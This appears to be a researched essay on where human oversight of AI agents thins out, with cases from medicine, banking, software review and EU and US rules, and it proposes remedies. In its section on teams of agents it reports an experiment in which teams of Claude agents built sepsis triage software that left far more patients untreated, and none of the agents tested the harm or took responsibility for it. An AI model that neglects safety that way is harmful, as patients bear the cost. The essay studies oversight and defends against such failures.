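Agents at OpenAI still do little of the high-level planning. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, they mostly write code, run evaluations, fix infrastructure and monitor runs. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop". But the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

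The Rundown AI also describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found and fixed a fault in a data pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer kept control of deployment, the one step that could affect everybody else's work.

### Medicine: paperwork and narrow decisions

Doctors have adopted software that listens to consultations and drafts notes for them to correct and sign. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team that had built an agent to prepare insurance approval requests for clinicians. Both jobs are tedious, and a doctor who was in the room can easily spot a mistake in the notes, so they fit either hypothesis.

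Software was making one medical decision before either of these tools became common. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images. In a trial with 900 patients, the software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

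This case fits poorly with the second hypothesis, because a missed diagnosis can leave a patient blind. The FDA wanted the software because about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. Those patients would often have had no test otherwise, so software that misses 13% of cases is still a big improvement. Militaries similarly accepted unreliable drones in places where people could not go. The software is also a single-purpose classifier, far simpler than an agent.

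### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went further in January 2026, when it let an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The agent can extend prescriptions for about 190 drugs by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a March commentary in a medical journal, says that doctors check the agent's decisions for the first 250 patients. After that, Doctronic plans to check a 10% sample, and later a random sample.

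As with refuse collection, the people who want to automate prescription renewals find the job duller than some of the people who do it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls renewals routine, repetitive work that slows clinics down. The state's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it began, asked for its suspension in April. The board argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

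Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. Doctors thought 31% of the agent's referrals were unnecessary, so it erred towards caution.

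So for every 1,000 requests, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals, and neither doctor would agree with about 22 of them. Many of those 22 would do no harm, because a doctor may only have wanted a blood test first. But checking a 10% sample would catch only about two of the 22.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and the state has since begun an independent one. About three months in, the Utah office had received no reports of serious harm. This is weak evidence of how safe the agent would be acting alone, because a clinician still had to authorise every renewal. Even if 250 unsupervised patients had no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

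The benefits are uncertain too. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicine, and that trouble getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Taken at face value, those figures would mean about 37,500 deaths a year, but many of those patients may need cheaper medicine more than faster renewals. The Utah office says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefit.

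In October Utah approved three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, more prescription renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

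Nine months earlier, the state had reassured people that Doctronic's agent would not issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health is a different company, so the software hasn't moved to a second job as the Predator did. But the state has moved from renewals to first prescriptions while evidence from the first pilot is still thin. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget quotes, worries that once a clinic or state has accepted a tool, its maker may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it got at the start.

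### Finance: fast decisions, then slow ones

Banks let software make decisions decades before today's AI agents. Since the 1990s, programs have scored card payments for signs of fraud and blocked suspicious ones while the customer waits at the till. No employee could review each payment in a second or two, so this is another case where machines decide because people are too slow. Mistakes are also fairly easy to undo. A customer whose card is wrongly blocked can call the bank or use another card, and the bank can usually refund a fraudulent payment.

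Money-laundering checks are slower and much more tedious. Software flags unusual transactions, and employees work through the alerts, most of which turn out to be innocent. An agent can collect the account history and draft a summary for an employee to read. Closing the alert is the harder step, because an investigator will find out if the agent flags an honest customer, but the bank may never know if it clears a criminal. The second hypothesis therefore predicts that banks will let agents prepare cases long before they let them close cases, while tedium alone would favour handing over both at once.

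Pan and colleagues' 44% figure for finance and banking doesn't separate these jobs, so it can't answer the question. Lending is a mixed case. Lenders have used automatic credit scores for decades, and a bank can absorb a few bad loans, but an applicant the software wrongly rejects may lose a house to another buyer.

Anthropic's data include agents that appear to trade cryptocurrency by themselves. Claude rated them 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. If they were, the risk rating looks too low, because most cryptocurrency payments are irreversible. This is a good reason to treat the ratings as rough estimates.

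### Scoring the cases

The scores in this table are rough judgements, and the dates show when each use began on a meaningful scale or as an official pilot.

| Job | Tedium | Danger, and to whom | Ease of checking | Ease of undoing | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious card payments | High, and too fast for people | Low, to customers | Medium | High | 1990s |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Medium | High, to patients | Medium | Low | 2018 |
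| Drafting doctors' notes | High | Medium, to patients | High | High until the doctor signs | Early 2020s |
| Programming with agents | Low to medium | Usually low, to users | High | High | 2025 |
| Preparing money-laundering cases | High | Medium, to customers | Medium | High | Mid-2020s |
| Closing money-laundering alerts | High | Medium, to the public | Low | Low | Unclear |
| Monitoring AI training runs | High | Low, to the company | High | High | By 2026 |
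| Renewing prescriptions | High | High, to patients | Medium | Low to medium | 2026, with doctors approving |
| First prescriptions for acne | Medium | Medium, to patients | Medium | Low to medium | Approved October 2026, with doctors reviewing |

The order of recent adoption fits how easily work can be checked and undone better than how tedious it is. Programming scores low on tedium, but people began using agents for it early. Renewing prescriptions is very tedious, but agents started doing it late, in one state, with a doctor approving each case. Tedium still matters among jobs that are easy to check, where people seem happiest to hand over note-taking and monitoring.

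The two oldest cases are exceptions. Card payments went to software for speed, and eye screening partly because many patients had no better option. Both reasons also appeared in the military cases, so they carry over to civilian work better than tedium or danger does.

Anyone who scores these jobs now already knows when software took them over, which weakens the comparison. It also covers too few jobs to show a reliable pattern. A fairer test would ask people who don't know the dates to score a hundred office tasks, then check two years later which ones agents had taken over.

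### The danger falls on somebody else

Militaries usually saw danger to the worker as a reason to use a machine. In medicine and finance, a machine's failure can harm the patient or customer, so the danger is a reason not to use one.

When a clinic uses an agent to renew prescriptions, its doctors save time, but the patient bears most of the harm if the agent misses a dangerous combination of drugs. The clinic may have less reason to be careful than a bomb disposal team, whose members see at once when a robot fails. A patient's side effect may appear weeks later in another hospital, where nobody connects it with the renewal.

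Strawser's argument that commanders must spare soldiers unnecessary risk doesn't apply either, because a doctor who signs a renewal runs no physical risk. The closest military comparison to the patients is the people on the ground during a drone strike, who also had no say in the choice of machine. The comparison is imperfect because patients in Utah ask for the renewal and can choose to see a doctor instead.

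The better moral argument for medical agents is that they may reach people who would otherwise get no care. The agent only has to be better than going without for someone who has run out of blood pressure pills and can't get an appointment for two months, but it has to be about as good as a doctor for someone who would have seen theirs next week. Utah could ask each patient what they would have done without the service, and the answers should affect how many mistakes the state is willing to accept.

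A few agents do work that would endanger a person doing it. One of the riskiest groups of actions in Anthropic's data involved moving reactive chemicals, such as metallic sodium, in laboratories. Claude rated this group 4.8 out of 10 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy, so the agents mostly appeared to follow explicit instructions. Some of these actions may have been simulated, but any real ones resemble the use of a bomb disposal robot, where the machine is close to the hazard and a person makes the decisions.

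## Where are oversight gaps for AI agents likely to appear first?

Oversight gaps will probably appear first in software teams, where agents already write more code than people can review, and in offices that let agents prepare decisions about people's benefits, loans or treatment. Armed forces lost oversight of their machines when rules covered only weapons, when reviewers ran out of time, when nobody tested systems or recorded failures, and when they gave an existing machine a new job without having to buy anything. Users of AI agents face similar problems.

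The evidence for these equivalents is uneven. Researchers have measured the shortage of reviewers inside a real company, but have seen teams of agents neglect safety only in experiments. Most of the rest is inference from how the rules work.

### Preparatory work that counts as low risk

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out unarmed support systems, and the European Union's AI Act has a comparable exemption. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI in its Annex III, such as judging who qualifies for public benefits, and calls them high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider (usually the company that supplies the system) opt out if the system only does one of these things:

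- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's judgement unless someone properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that comes later

The provider judges for itself whether it qualifies to opt out, but it can't do so if the system profiles people, for example by evaluating their health or finances.

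The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. They treat software as preparatory if it points a benefits officer to the relevant law, but not if it recommends an outcome. Linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a provider can't escape the high-risk category by splitting a decision into harmless-looking steps. Adding a person who signs off isn't enough to escape it either. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator selects the targets. But the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

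The high-risk rules for Annex III uses don't apply until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note on the timetable, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026.

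Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use an agent to rank people without any of these duties, while a benefits office using the same software would eventually have to meet them all.

### From summarising to deciding

In this invented example, a disability benefits office brings in an agent to help its officers with claims. The last column applies the Commission's draft guidelines to this case.

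| Stage | What the agent does | What the officer does | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files documents by type and removes duplicates | Reads the whole file, 10 claims a day | No |
| 2 | Also writes a one-page summary | Reads the summary, then the file | Arguable |
| 3 | The same as in stage 2 | Handles 30 claims a day and opens one file in ten | Arguable |
| 4 | Also suggests whether to pay | Usually agrees | Yes |

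Whether the summary in stage 2 counts as preparatory is arguable, because summarising a file means judging what matters enough to include. In the Commission's example of a harmless filing system for visa applications, the system must not hide documents or label any of them "less useful". A provider could still reasonably call a summary preparatory as long as the officer goes on to read the file.

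The agent effectively starts deciding claims in stage 3, although the software is the same as in stage 2. The office has only raised its daily target, which cuts the time for each claim from 45 minutes to 15. If the summaries for 2% of claims omit a document that would change the outcome, an officer who handles 6,600 claims a year would get 132 such summaries. An officer who opened one file in ten would catch about 13 of them and sign the wrong decision on the other 119.

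It is unclear whether any rule would require the office to do another review at that point. The European Commission warns that an organisation can take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. But a manager who raises a target may not see that as changing the system's purpose. A provider that opts out must at least document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. But that record would describe the agent as the provider designed it in stage 2.

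American rules on clinical software leave a similar opening. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports medical decisions escapes review as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, which is why the eye-screening software IDx-DR needed authorisation.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
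- It makes recommendations to a health professional and not to the patient.
- The professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition concerns whether a doctor *can* check the recommendation, but a doctor with 60 patients that day may not do so. An agent that moves from summarising records to recommending a treatment could therefore stay exempt in the United States, while a benefits agent that made the same move in Europe would become high-risk. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its guidance, saying it would not enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This makes sense for a doctor who knows the field, but a single recommendation is also easier to accept without thinking than a list of options.

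The exemptions are documented, but the prediction that offices and clinics will gradually use exempt systems for more consequential tasks is inferred from cases such as Maven, which went from labelling video to proposing targets.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

The best evidence of overwhelmed reviewers comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

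The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers wrote comments on about 39% of pull requests at first and about 21% later, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

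Unreviewed code grew more than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 were merged or closed without human review. By the end of the period there were 310, and about 99 had no human review. Reviewers commented on about 65 pull requests, up from 39, so the increase didn't come from reviewers doing less.

The same study also gives good reason not to be alarmed. If reviewers were missing more faults, developers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

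He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices the fault, and neither measure covers security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so it may not be typical.

Other data suggest that the pattern extends beyond one company but varies a lot. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with AI code itself. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the reviewed share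 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment.

Reviewers in other fields will probably fall behind in the same way as agents produce more drafts. The reassuring part of the software case may not carry over, because software has automatic tests and a simple way to undo a change, while a benefits office has neither for a wrongly refused claim. If the claimant doesn't appeal, the office's figures will look as good as the software company's did.

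### Teams of agents in which nobody checks

When several agents share a job, each may do its own part well while none checks the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the task was designed so that it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between exceeding the budget and leaving more patients with sepsis untreated.

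Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, each building one part. They typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

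More capable models weren't always worse in teams. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on another task.

The sepsis teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Across the models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points, but the lead shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use when each bystander at an emergency leaves it to someone else to help. This explanation fit the news task results less well.

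Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

These experiments used impossible goals and models from one company, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The teams got closer to the cost goal, so they didn't exactly malfunction, but it is worrying that they made a choice about patients' lives without any agent taking responsibility for it. It is an inference that this would happen in hospitals or banks, and a buyer could test it fairly cheaply by giving the same job to one agent and to a team.

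### New uses that need no new approval

An administrator can tick a box to let a read-only agent change records. Dallas police turned a bomb disposal robot into a weapon without new equipment, and repurposing an agent may be even easier.

The company that He and colleagues studied provides a small real example. At first, its AI reviewers advised people alongside human reviewers, but late in the study the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval, without a person's sign-off. He and colleagues report no accident as a result, and the change may well have been sensible.

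Existing rules would often miss an expansion of an agent's permissions. The European Commission explains that the original AI Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules started only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Wider permissions may not change the design. In the United States, exempt clinical software has no approval to renew.

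There is little direct evidence on how often organisations widen an agent's permissions without a review. This prediction therefore rests mostly on the military cases and on Anthropic's finding that experienced programmers let its agent run without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do.

### Is low-risk work how institutions learn to oversee?

Many people would draw the opposite lesson, that organisations should start with low-risk work because it teaches them how to supervise agents. A clerk who finds mistakes in meeting notes learns what kinds to expect while the mistakes do little harm. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment offers some support, since people with a little knowledge of AI trusted it too much and those with more did so less. If everyone has to pass through the overconfident stage, it is safer to do so while checking meeting notes than while checking prescriptions.

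European lawmakers make a related argument in the regulation amending the AI Act, writing that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the rest. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. Each member state should have one running by August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules apply.

This is a good argument for starting small, but experience doesn't automatically lead to learning. The British Army's bomb disposal teams got safer because they examined every death and changed their methods. At the software company, the share of code that people reviewed fell over the ten months after its technology chief set the target. The company may have learned which changes didn't need human review, which would also fit the flat share of reversals.

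Planting known errors in an agent's work, as the Pentagon could do with Agent Network, would help show whether staff are still checking it carefully. If they catch fewer of the errors after a year, they are just getting used to the agent, and the office shouldn't give it more important work yet.

### Which remedies would help?

Approval should depend on what an agent may do and what people use it for, because the same model can write meeting notes or refuse a benefit claim. Checking every agent is impractical, since spending an hour on each of the half-million that Pentagon staff have built would take about 280 people a full year. Agents that only read and draft could go ahead without review, while those that send, pay, delete or decide would need approval. If 1% of the agents fell into the second group, three people could review them in a year.

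Sorting by permission wouldn't catch the benefits office, because its agent only drafted. Offices like that need a review triggered by a measurable sign that use has widened. The benefits office could log the share of claims for which officers open the full file. When that share drops from every claim to one in ten, the office should treat the agent as if it were making the decisions. The FDA has a useful tool for software that counts as a medical device. It can approve a maker's plan for future updates in advance, so that only changes outside the plan need a new application.

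Records of minor failures would make the other remedies work better. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, but a summary that omits a doctor's letter won't qualify. Aviation has a better model in NASA's confidential reporting system, which has collected reports of near misses since 1976 from pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties in return. Busy clerks may not bother to file reports, so it helps if the software keeps the record automatically. He et al. could argue against alarm only because the company's systems had logged every reversed change.

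Naming someone as responsible has the best experimental support, although the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams was itself an agent. That lead could also change any file, and a person with the title but no power to stop the work would probably achieve much less. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks the companies that make them to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) stresses that the people given these responsibilities also need staff, money, information and computing power. But the code applies to model makers, so the benefits office would have to name its own person.

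### Would the White House audits reach these gaps?

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company must also set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

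The audits implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Missing the deadline carries no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

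Auditors could examine some of these gaps inside the six companies, which use their own agents heavily. They could check how much AI-written code people review and whether anyone is responsible for what a team of agents produces. They could ask for tests of teams as well as single agents, since a model that passes alone may do badly in a group.

They are much less likely to reach the benefits office or the clinic. An audit of a model can't show that an office has tripled its daily target or that its officers have stopped opening files. Customers can also build agents on models from companies outside the accord. The six companies do have some evidence that their customers lack, such as how often users across many organisations let agents act without asking. Auditors could press them to publish those figures regularly by type of work, so that a hospital regulator could see agents being given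 wider permissions before patients were harmed.
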